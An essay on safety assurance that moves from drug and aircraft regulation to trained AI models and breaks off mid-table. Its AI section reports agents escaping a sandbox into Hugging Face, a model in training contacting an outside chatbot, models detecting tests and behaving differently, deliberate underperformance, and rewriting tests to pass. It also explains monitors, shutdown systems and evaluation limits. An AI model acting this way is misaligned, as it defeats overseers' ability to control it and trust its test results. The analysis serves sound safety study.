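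Under the law at the time, a company could begin selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey and her colleagues objected that the safety data were incomplete, and each time the company resubmitted, the 60 days started again. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal reporting nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked the company what it knew about the nerve damage, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In earlier research on malaria drugs, she had seen that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine as adult rabbits could.

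The company contacted Kelsey and her superiors about fifty times to complain or to hurry her, but her superiors supported her. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples to try on patients.

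Kelsey had all three kinds of independence. Her work on quinine led her to ask a question that the company hadn't answered, she earned nothing from sales, and the company couldn't overrule her. She noticed that the evidence was too weak for the company's claim. Because the company had the burden of proof, this was enough to block the drug, even though she hadn't predicted the birth defects. Congress strengthened that burden in 1962 by requiring the FDA to approve a new drug before a company could sell it. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object.

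Koopman wants assessors of self-driving cars to have a similar power. He asks whether they put their opinion in writing, and whether a negative opinion stops the launch or only advises managers. If a company can't launch without a positive assessment, he argues, the pressure to meet the deadline becomes pressure to pass the assessment. A company might then pressure the assessor, as Boeing did with the simulator tests, so the veto is useful only if the company can't also choose, pay or dismiss the assessor. Evaluators of AI companies face a similar problem when they depend on those companies for access.

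### What refusal costs

People remember Frances Kelsey for delaying thalidomide because the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Delaying a good drug attracts less attention, although patients may die waiting for it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 US drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics point out that the number was already falling before the law, and that it fell in other countries too. But every approval system must cause some delay, and the patients harmed by it are hard to identify.

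Suppose 70 per cent of new medical devices are safe and each of these saves 10 lives a year, while each unsafe device kills 100 people before anyone withdraws it. A review that takes a year and stops 80 per cent of the unsafe devices would lose an average of 0.7 × 10, or 7, lives per device through delay and save 0.3 × 0.8 × 100, or 24. If hospitals noticed an unsafe device after only 20 deaths, the review would save 4.8 lives per device, fewer than the 7 lost through delay. Holding back a product therefore makes most sense when its harm could grow large before anyone recognises it, as it did with thalidomide.

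The public blames officials much more for the disasters they approve than for the benefits they delay, which should make them too cautious. Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency that regulates it, can instead make them too lenient. It often happens because the agency depends on the industry for information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed capture for the FAA's failures and described cases in which managers had overruled the agency's experts in Boeing's favour, including one about protecting the 787 from lightning. Managers may sometimes have good reasons to overrule an expert, but in a survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56 per cent thought that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

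Capture can also come from shared ideas, without any favours. Downer notes that the FAA thinks of a safe aircraft mainly as one that doesn't crash. Campaigners for smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats therefore struggled to get a hearing. Yet most crashes are survivable, and by some estimates fire and fumes cause about three-quarters of the deaths in them. A regulator who had never taken money from industry could still overlook these deaths if she measured safety only by the number of crashes.

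A captured regulator can be worse than no regulator if people go on trusting it. In the same market, where 70 per cent of devices are safe, suppose a reviewer approves all the safe devices and stops 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. Her approval then raises the probability that a device is safe from 70 to 92 per cent. If the industry captures her and she stops only 10 per cent of the unsafe devices, her approval raises it only to 72 per cent. A hospital that doesn't know she has become less strict may rely on her approval and cancel its own tests. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case probably gave the same kind of false reassurance.

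Defenders of delegation point out that manufacturers have their own reason to want safe products, since crashes can ruin them. But this long-term interest may not guide managers who are working to this year's deadline. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, passengers lost confidence in the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. Boeing had that example in its own history and still built MCAS around one sensor, in a programme whose managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

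Koopman claims that safety does not happen without independent oversight. He argues from incentives and offers no accident figures, so his claim is too strong, though the experiments in Gujarat and California give it some support. The claim that insiders know best is only partly true. According to the House committee, Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The authorised representative who asked about the single sensor in 2015 understood the danger better, but no rule required them to pass the question on to the FAA.

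## How the grounds combine, and how much doubt remains

Boeing could cite tests, engineering analysis, a careful software process and the FAA's approval for the 737 MAX, yet two of the aircraft crashed. Makers often combine several imperfect grounds like these, hoping that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. How well this works depends on how likely the whole safety argument is to be wrong, and on how dangerous the product would then be.

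### The chance that the argument is wrong

Engineers use the term epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, including the chance that a safety argument contains a mistake. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula that takes it into account. The probability of an accident the next time someone uses a new system is at most

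*pL* × *qL* + (1 − *pL*) × *qH*

- *qL* is the highest probability of failure on demand that the designers' claim allows (L stands for low).
- *pL* is the probability that their claim is true.
- *qH* is the highest probability of failure on demand that an assessor considers possible if the claim is false (H stands for high).

Suppose designers claim that a new aircraft type fails catastrophically on at most one flight in a billion. An assessor is 99 per cent sure that they are right, and certain that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000 even if they are wrong. The formula gives 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed rate.

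Almost all of that figure comes from the 1 per cent chance that the claim is false. If the designers did more work and claimed one failure in a trillion flights, or even that the aircraft could never fail, the bound would still be about one in 100,000 as long as their confidence stayed at 99 per cent. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent would cut the bound to about one in a million, and so would adding a backup that kept the failure rate below one in 10,000 even if the main claim was false.

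The formula gives an upper bound, so the aircraft may well be as safe as its designers say. But telling passengers only "one in a billion" leaves out the 1 per cent.

### What a clean record adds

British regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when they assessed the software that was to shut down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall that people at one stage seemed to treat one in 1,000 as certain because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000.

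The same paper calculates how confident they would have had to be. Suppose an assessor states only how sure she is that the failure rate is no worse than one in 10,000. The most pessimistic beliefs consistent with her statement are that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 if she is right, and that the system fails every time if she is wrong. On those beliefs, she must be 99.91 per cent sure of the one in 10,000 bound before she can use one in 1,000 as a safe figure. Her doubt must always be smaller than the failure rate she wants to claim, and few people could honestly claim to have so little doubt.

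The failure rate an assessor can rely on improves quickly once the system is in use, because a single demand met without failure rules out a system that always fails. After each such demand, she can apply Bayes' theorem and look again for the most pessimistic beliefs that fit her initial judgement, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. High failure rates soon become implausible, so the worst case shifts towards lower ones. An assessor who begins 99 per cent sure of a rate no worse than one in 2,000 can at first rely only on about one in 95. After 50 demands without failure, she can rely on about one in 1,750.

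More initial doubt takes longer to overcome. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, Bishop and colleagues find that she needs about 1,000 demands without a failure to lower her bound to one in 10,000. By the same method, she would need about 8,500 to reach one in 50,000. Her bound will never fall below one in 100,000 unless she gives some probability to the system having no dangerous faults at all.

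In this example, each ground adds to confidence. Someone who started with the complete ignorance that Littlewood and Strigini assumed would need about 10,000 failure-free demands to expect a failure rate of one in 10,000. The evidence from before the system went into use shortens that wait by about nine-tenths, even though the assessor gives it a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. As with the rule of three, this holds only if the demands match real use and somebody notices every failure.

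### Who goes first

If the system is a morphine pump, those 1,000 clean demands are treatments of patients. Suppose a failure kills the patient, and the pump fails an average of once in 100,000 treatments if the makers' claim is right and once in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 80 per cent confidence in the claim, the expected number of deaths in the first 1,000 treatments is about 0.21, of which about 0.2 comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong.

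The first patients bear this risk, while later patients benefit from what doctors learn, and the maker gains sales and evidence. This can be fair if the first patients have no better treatment and agree to the risk after hearing about the 20 per cent. It is much harder to defend if they could have had an older pump with a long record and nobody told them theirs was new.

A hospital can also make the early uses less dangerous. It could start on a ward where a nurse watches each patient's breathing, so that a wrong dose is caught before it kills someone. The maker can run representative tests on a bench, where a failure hurts nobody. It can also limit harm by releasing the pump slowly. If it ships 10,000 pumps on the first day, patients may have received thousands of treatments before anyone reports the first death.

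### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

For some technologies, even the first failure would be unacceptable. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. People had also feared that an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists wrote safety reports on both machines and concluded that the danger was negligible.

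Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that such a report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability that people need is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would be one in 1,000 if it were flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. This calculation has the same form as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's bound.

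A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals give. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although they know that a mistake could kill. Fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists who designed the test had predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

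The safety case for RHIC also contained a flaw. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and both have survived. One influential analysis used such evidence to put the risk of a strange-matter disaster below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent.

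After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect. If such collisions did destroy planets, everyone alive would be on a planet that had escaped by luck, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it looked. They corrected for this using data on when planets form and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

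Physicists gave several arguments that the LHC was safe, each needed only if the ones before it failed. They argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate. If it didn't, known physics suggested that it would keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that the Earth would have trapped. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach because a mistake in one argument does not invalidate the others.

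They still didn't think the report should settle the question. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. They stressed that the numbers were only an illustration.

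#### Objections

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, extra uncertainty probably means that the risk is higher than estimated, because almost any alternative figure is higher. It could just as well mean a lower risk if the estimate were 50 per cent.

Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Philosophers call a related worry "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) frames it as the question of whether a large enough alleged disaster could block almost any action. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the Earth, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The collider case is different because physicists had described how a collider might destroy the Earth.

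They admit that their own argument might also be flawed. But if there is even a 10 per cent chance that they are right to revise an estimate of one in a billion to one in a million, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million.

Ord and colleagues' case is weaker on the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument, the bound on the risk became about 2,000 times lower, so correcting that flaw revealed no added danger. The risk given a flaw might therefore be far below 0.15 per cent, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what it is. They do show that people shouldn't take the tiny numbers literally. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC's black-hole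 analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is that reliable. They don't show that the LHC was too dangerous to switch on.

### Two arguments for one claim

The LHC physicists used several arguments so that one could make up for a flaw in another. Some safety standards recommend the same for software, with a "two-legged" argument that combines, say, statistical testing with a proof that the program meets its specification. If each leg leaves a 10 per cent doubt, multiplying the doubts to get 99 per cent confidence is valid only if they are independent.

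Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety argument with two legs, a proof and testing, and found that such legs are seldom independent. The proof depends on the specification being right, and the tests depend on the oracle that judges each output. If the developers misunderstood what the system should do, the specification and the oracle are both likely to be wrong. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what it had been, a much smaller reduction than multiplying the two legs' doubts would suggest.

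An invented example shows why. Suppose 1,000 pump designs have passed their tests, and each is claimed to give a dangerous dose on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In 900 designs the specification is right: 850 have no faults, 40 have a fault so rare that they still satisfy the claim, and 10 do not satisfy it. In the other 100 the specification is wrong, and 30 of them do not satisfy the claim. So 960 of the 1,000 designs satisfy the claim, and a buyer should be 96 per cent confident that any given design does.

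Now the makers try to prove that each program meets its specification. Where the specification is right, the 850 faultless programs pass and the 50 with faults fail. If every program with a wrong specification also passes, as Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume, 950 designs have a proof, and 30 of those are too dangerous. Confidence rises only from 96 to 96.8 per cent, because the proof can't remove the dangerous designs whose specifications are wrong.

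A successful proof can even lower confidence. Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but only 200 of the 890 acceptable designs with a right specification have no faults, and the other 690 have a rare one. Testing alone still gives 96 per cent confidence. But only the 200 faultless designs and the 100 with wrong specifications now pass the proof. Thirty of these 300 are too dangerous, so confidence falls to 90 per cent. When real programs nearly always have some small fault, a perfect proof gives a buyer reason to doubt that the specification is right.

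Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge systems in practice. It depends on their pessimistic assumption that every program with a wrong specification passes. If only a tenth of those programs passed, confidence in the second case would rise to nearly 99 per cent. But the makers can't count on that, so they should have someone who didn't write the specification decide what the tests treat as a correct dose.

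### A backup that may be perfect

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that the failure rates of two ordinary programs cannot simply be multiplied to get the probability that both fail. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a special case in which multiplying is legitimate.

Suppose the pump's main program is complicated, and long testing shows that it fails to stop a dangerous dose on one demand in 1,000. A separate cut-off can also stop the dose, and it is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it has no fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. Careful analysis leaves a one in 100 chance that it isn't perfect. The argument then goes as follows:

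1. A dangerous dose gets through only if the main program fails and the cut-off is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect cut-off fails every time the main program does.
3. Once we know the two probabilities, learning that the cut-off is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether the main program will fail on a particular demand.
4. So the chance of a dangerous dose is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000.

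The third step would be false for two ordinary programs, because if one fails, the demand is probably difficult and the other is more likely to fail too. But the difficulty of a demand doesn't affect whether the cut-off contains a fault.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them can be linked. If the main program fails a test because its developers misread a requirement, she should worry that whoever designed the cut-off misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate allowance, *C*, for mistakes that would defeat both the program and the cut-off. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 1 in 100,000 for such common causes. Using that figure for *C* doubles the pump's total to about 2 in 100,000.

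Improving the cut-off then brings only a limited benefit. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* calculates the total for a cut-off with a ten times lower chance of imperfection, one in 1,000, and gets about 1.1 in 100,000. The total can't fall below *C*, however good the two channels are.

An Airbus A340 had a failure of this kind in February 2005, on a flight from Hong Kong to London. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. The one it chose had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft was designed to suppress that warning unless both computers had failed. Because the aircraft counted the faulty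 computer as working, it lost both the pumping and the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby also quote a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that doesn't need the assessor's doubts to be independent. If she is 95 per cent sure that the main program fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that the cut-off's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, she can be 85 per cent sure that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. But if the pair's failure rate could be one in 1,000 when that claim is false, the remaining 15 per cent doubt alone puts the bound on the failure rate at 1.5 in 10,000.

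### Should anyone put a number on doubt?

All these calculations need someone to supply a figure such as 99 per cent, and critics doubt that anyone can do so reliably. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case. For nine of the methods, they found examples that produced implausible answers. For two of the other three, they found no worked example in the published papers that they could reproduce.

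Some of the methods could hide missing evidence. Suppose a method scores the evidence on each hazard from 1 to 5 and takes the average. A pump with excellent evidence on 20 hazards and none on whether it can give a fatal dose would score 4.8. Nešić et al. (2021) describe the idea of accepting a claim once its score passes a threshold, and anyone who did so might approve that pump.

The papers also gave very little evidence that the methods worked. Most offered only an example with a plausible result. The exceptions were an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone recommends using them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) also reject a single score. They want assessors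 to look separately at the positive case for a claim, the case against it and the doubts that remain.

Bishop and colleagues reply that leaving doubt out of the calculation deprives decision makers of a way to check for basic errors. A regulator who approves a pump without discussing the chance that its safety case is wrong has in effect treated that chance as small enough to ignore. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly argues about risk in general that when people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, they must use rough probabilities because they have no others.

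Both sides seem right, because they are mostly talking about different things. Graydon and Holloway criticise methods that are supposed to work out how confident people should be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini take that confidence as given, and their formula shows what follows from it. A regulator can't use the formula to check whether 99 per cent is the right figure, but can use it to see that the whole decision depends on that figure. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, suggests that very cautious results can also warn regulators who hear bolder claims based on looser reasoning.

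People can often use the formula without agreeing on exactly how likely a safety claim is to be false. Suppose a hospital will accept a new pump if the risk of a fatal dose is below about one in 10,000 per treatment. The maker claims a risk of one in a million, and the hospital's engineers think it could be as high as one in 100 if the claim is false. The pump is then acceptable only if the chance that the claim is false is below about 1 per cent. The hospital can compare that limit with how often such claims have been false, which Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study. If 4 of the last 100 pumps with similar approvals had a dangerous design fault, the maker needs to explain why its claim is at most a quarter as likely to be false.

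## AI systems that are trained rather than written

When a hospital doubts a pump maker's claim, the maker can show which lines of the program enforce the dose limit. The developer of a large AI model can't do this, because nobody wrote the part that determines how the model behaves.

The developer's engineers write a program that trains the model. The program first feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until the model predicts well what comes next. During reinforcement learning, the next stage, people or other programs score what the model does, and the training program adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished model consists of those numbers, and an engineer could read every one of them without learning whether the model will stay out of a computer it has no permission to enter.

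*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that developers don't know what their systems will be able to do until they test them, and sometimes still don't know after testing. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on predicting a model's abilities before training it: "it's like a fun guessing game for us".

### What becomes of the argument from intent

AI developers state their intentions more fully than most engineers do. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both describe at length, in ordinary prose, how the company wants its models to behave, for example when two people give conflicting instructions. This leaves less doubt than usual about what the designers meant.

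But the argument also depends on the model having the properties its designers intended, and training makes that harder to establish. Programmers choose each line of code to carry out a specification, and a reviewer can check the code against it. In training, the designers' intentions affect the model only through the examples and scores they choose.

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty pump software and scores each attempt by how many automatic tests the program then passes. The model can get a high score by fixing the program or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. The developer's published document may list honesty as a requirement, but this won't change the result unless the training also rewards honesty, and whoever scores honesty can be fooled too.

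A developer knows without investigating that she is running a certain training program with certain scores, because she is doing so on purpose. But she has to find out by observation what kind of model comes out, much as the detective in Anscombe's example had to watch what the shopper put in his basket. Makers of trained systems therefore have maker's knowledge of the training but very little such knowledge of the model.

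The published documents still give outsiders a standard to test the model against and a chance to object to the standard itself. They are far too informal for a proof, so supporters of guaranteed safe AI want to replace them with mathematics.

In a blog post of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also warned that even a system designed to act in line with human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding (reported in Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). On this view, a model could turn out as its designers meant and still be unsafe.

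### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer by itself. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. The company had kept the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut them off from the outside world. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models.

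A smaller escape followed in September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state's count depends heavily on what it includes as an incident.

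These cases don't show how often models depart from their designers' intentions. For that, people need tests and records of use.

On 18 November OpenAI said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI presumably intended GPT-6.1 Astra to be as safe as the models it did release, so it needed something other than its intentions to decide which to hold back.

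### Why a clean test shows less

The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A morphine pump cannot detect whether it is delivering the drug to a patient or a beaker, but a language model may detect a test from clues such as an unusually tidy set of files or an opportunity to misbehave that looks planted, and could then behave differently.

*OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна on an OpenAI post, describes OpenAI's warning that more capable models detect signs of an artificial environment and adjust their behaviour to what the developers appear to expect. Passing the tests therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour after release.

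An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule on one real task in 1,000, and testers give it 10,000 tasks. If it doesn't recognise any of them as tests, they should expect about ten violations, and seeing none would be almost impossible. Now suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the tasks as tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 1,000 tasks are informative, and the chance of seeing no violations is about 37 per cent. Testers who saw none and didn't know about the recognition would report that the model breaks the rule at most 3 times in 10,000, when their evidence supports only a limit of 3 in 1,000. If the model recognised every test, their evidence would support no limit.

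Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. OpenAI also studied metagaming, which is roughly when a model reasons about how it is being judged. According to the same report, models that did this more obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. Perhaps they worked out that nothing was at stake in the test. Whatever the reason, the test results were wrong, and testers can't correct for such an error if they don't know its direction.

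A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be using it. A pharmacist asking about a lethal dose of morphine and a distraught teenager asking the same thing should get different answers, so developers want some variation. But testers then have to cover each kind of user separately. If distraught teenagers make up 2 per cent of a test of 10,000 conversations, the test includes only 200 conversations with them. If the model never fails in the test, the result rules out a failure rate above about 1.5 per cent for that group, a bound 50 times weaker than the one for users in general.

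Developers also change their models often, and strictly speaking, testers must restart their count after each change. Developers can argue, as aircraft makers do, that the new version resembles the old one, but a small amount of further training may change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence about a model's safety. Fixed tests let it compare one model with the next, but cover only problems it already knows about. Observing real use avoids the artificial setting of a test. Adversarial auditing uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour, and finds faults that the other two methods miss. But its results depend on the auditors' methods and resources, and like any search for faults, it can't show how often a fault occurs in normal use.

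### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that has long warned about advanced AI. They want developers to write down what their tests take for granted. A typical evaluation for dangerous abilities goes like this. The evaluators think of ways a model might cause harm, design safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. The inference needs at least three premises:

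1. The evaluators have thought of every way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. A model that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail at the dangerous one.
3. The evaluators got the model to do as well as it can.

A model can pass a safety evaluation and still be dangerous. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could steal a company's files, so they have it attack a practice computer, and they pass it because the attack fails. The model might still be able to talk an employee into sending the files. It might also have been able to break into the computer but failed because the evaluators gave it poor tools or because it underperformed on purpose.

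Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these premises when the concern is people misusing a model. Evaluators can give themselves advantages that a criminal won't have, such as a version of the model without its safety training. If they still can't get it to do the task, a criminal with an ordinary account probably can't either. For harm that a model causes on its own, evaluators have to find the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about this case because they know of no way to show that evaluators have reached that limit.

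Predictions about future models need even more evidence. Developers often plan to watch for a milder ability that should appear before a dangerous one, and to stop when they see it. For example, a model will probably learn to write simple programs before it can hide a flaw in complicated ones. But in general, nobody knows what order abilities will appear in, or whether the gap between them will be long enough for anyone to react.

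Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish their assumptions, unless publication would help attackers, and have outside experts review the justifications. They also say development of high-risk systems should stop if the justifications are inadequate.

Publishing the list of assumptions seems hard to object to, since it takes little effort and shows readers what a clean result depends on. The power to stop development is more open to objection. The authors hold that some of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a regulator who followed their view strictly would probably have to halt the most advanced work at once, which the authors may well welcome. A developer who thinks the danger remote would reply that people shouldn't give up a useful technology just because nobody can prove it harmless. The dispute is about who carries the burden of proof, as it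 was for new drugs in 1962, and the answer depends on how bad the worst outcome could be.

### Safety cases for AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to fit such assumptions and test results into safety cases. In an early proposal that year, Buhl and colleagues suggested that developers use a safety case to argue that a model is safe enough for a particular kind of release. They took the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what a safety case might contain.

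Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and keep revising it until they scrap the machine. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The three, who come from the University of York's safety engineering tradition, think such cases amount to arguing that the model is safe because its developer looked for problems at release and found none. No other industry would accept that, they say. Airlines rely not only on an engine's test results but also on the decisions engineers made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm.

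Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how safety arguments are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument to connect the two. That argument would have had to address the premises that Barnett and Thiergart list. Feakins and colleagues also think that a developer's working culture matters more, if anything, when a system is powerful and hard to understand, and they reject a suggestion that it matters only for less capable systems.

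Much of this is persuasive, but an AI developer can't predict the effects of her choices as well as an engine designer can. An engineer who makes a part thicker has a good theory of why that makes it stronger. An AI developer can remove material on dangerous biology from the training data, a measure Feakins and colleagues mention, but she has no comparable theory of what the model will then be unable to do. A record of careful decisions would therefore support less confidence in her model than in an engine, though it would still help a reviewer see where she had ignored a warning during training.

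Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks safety cases make people reason worse and would rather developers collected evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing safety cases done badly. His worry has some basis, since the Nimrod's safety case was done badly.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards the York group's position. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, the company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a leading model. This moves the argument from release to the earlier stage of training. But the company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard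 to foresee.

By November OpenAI said that a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before public release. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. A reader could therefore take "we have a safety case" to mean either that OpenAI's own people have approved a document its procedure requires, or that OpenAI has an argument as strong as those for a reactor, which it says it can't yet produce.

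The Insider also describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI built to shut models down. Before a model produces any output, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. If staff stop a task, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the models get no permission and stop, on the same principle as a dead man's handle. In November, Control Room covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. An outsider could test such a safeguard without understanding the model, which makes it better evidence than a statement about the model's character.

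OpenAI uses a second model to monitor each leading model during training, and according to OpenAI, this monitor caught the September escape. The monitor works best when the other model's written reasoning is explicit, for instance when it includes a plan to cheat. But the monitor is also trained, and if its training data and methods were similar, it may miss the same problems as the model it monitors, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes while working independently.

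### Evaluators inside the company

If a company writes, reviews and approves its own safety case, someone else ought to check it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter on what such a promise should mean. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out their conditions:

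- Evaluators should control what they publish. The developer shouldn't own them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods and the terms of their access, and developers should be able to redact only a few kinds of sensitive information, for a limited time.
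- Developers shouldn't be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, by lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should get the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff.

The condition about other business is justified because a consultancy that sells a developer's products, or advises it on something else, has revenue at stake even if its fee for the evaluation is fixed. But the signatories don't ask for what the experimenters did in Gujarat, where someone other than the polluter chose the auditors and paid them from a common fund. A developer could therefore meet all five conditions and still choose its own evaluators.

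OpenAI announced its first four on 16 November. All of them study AI models for a living, and the work differs a good deal between them:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may talk to |
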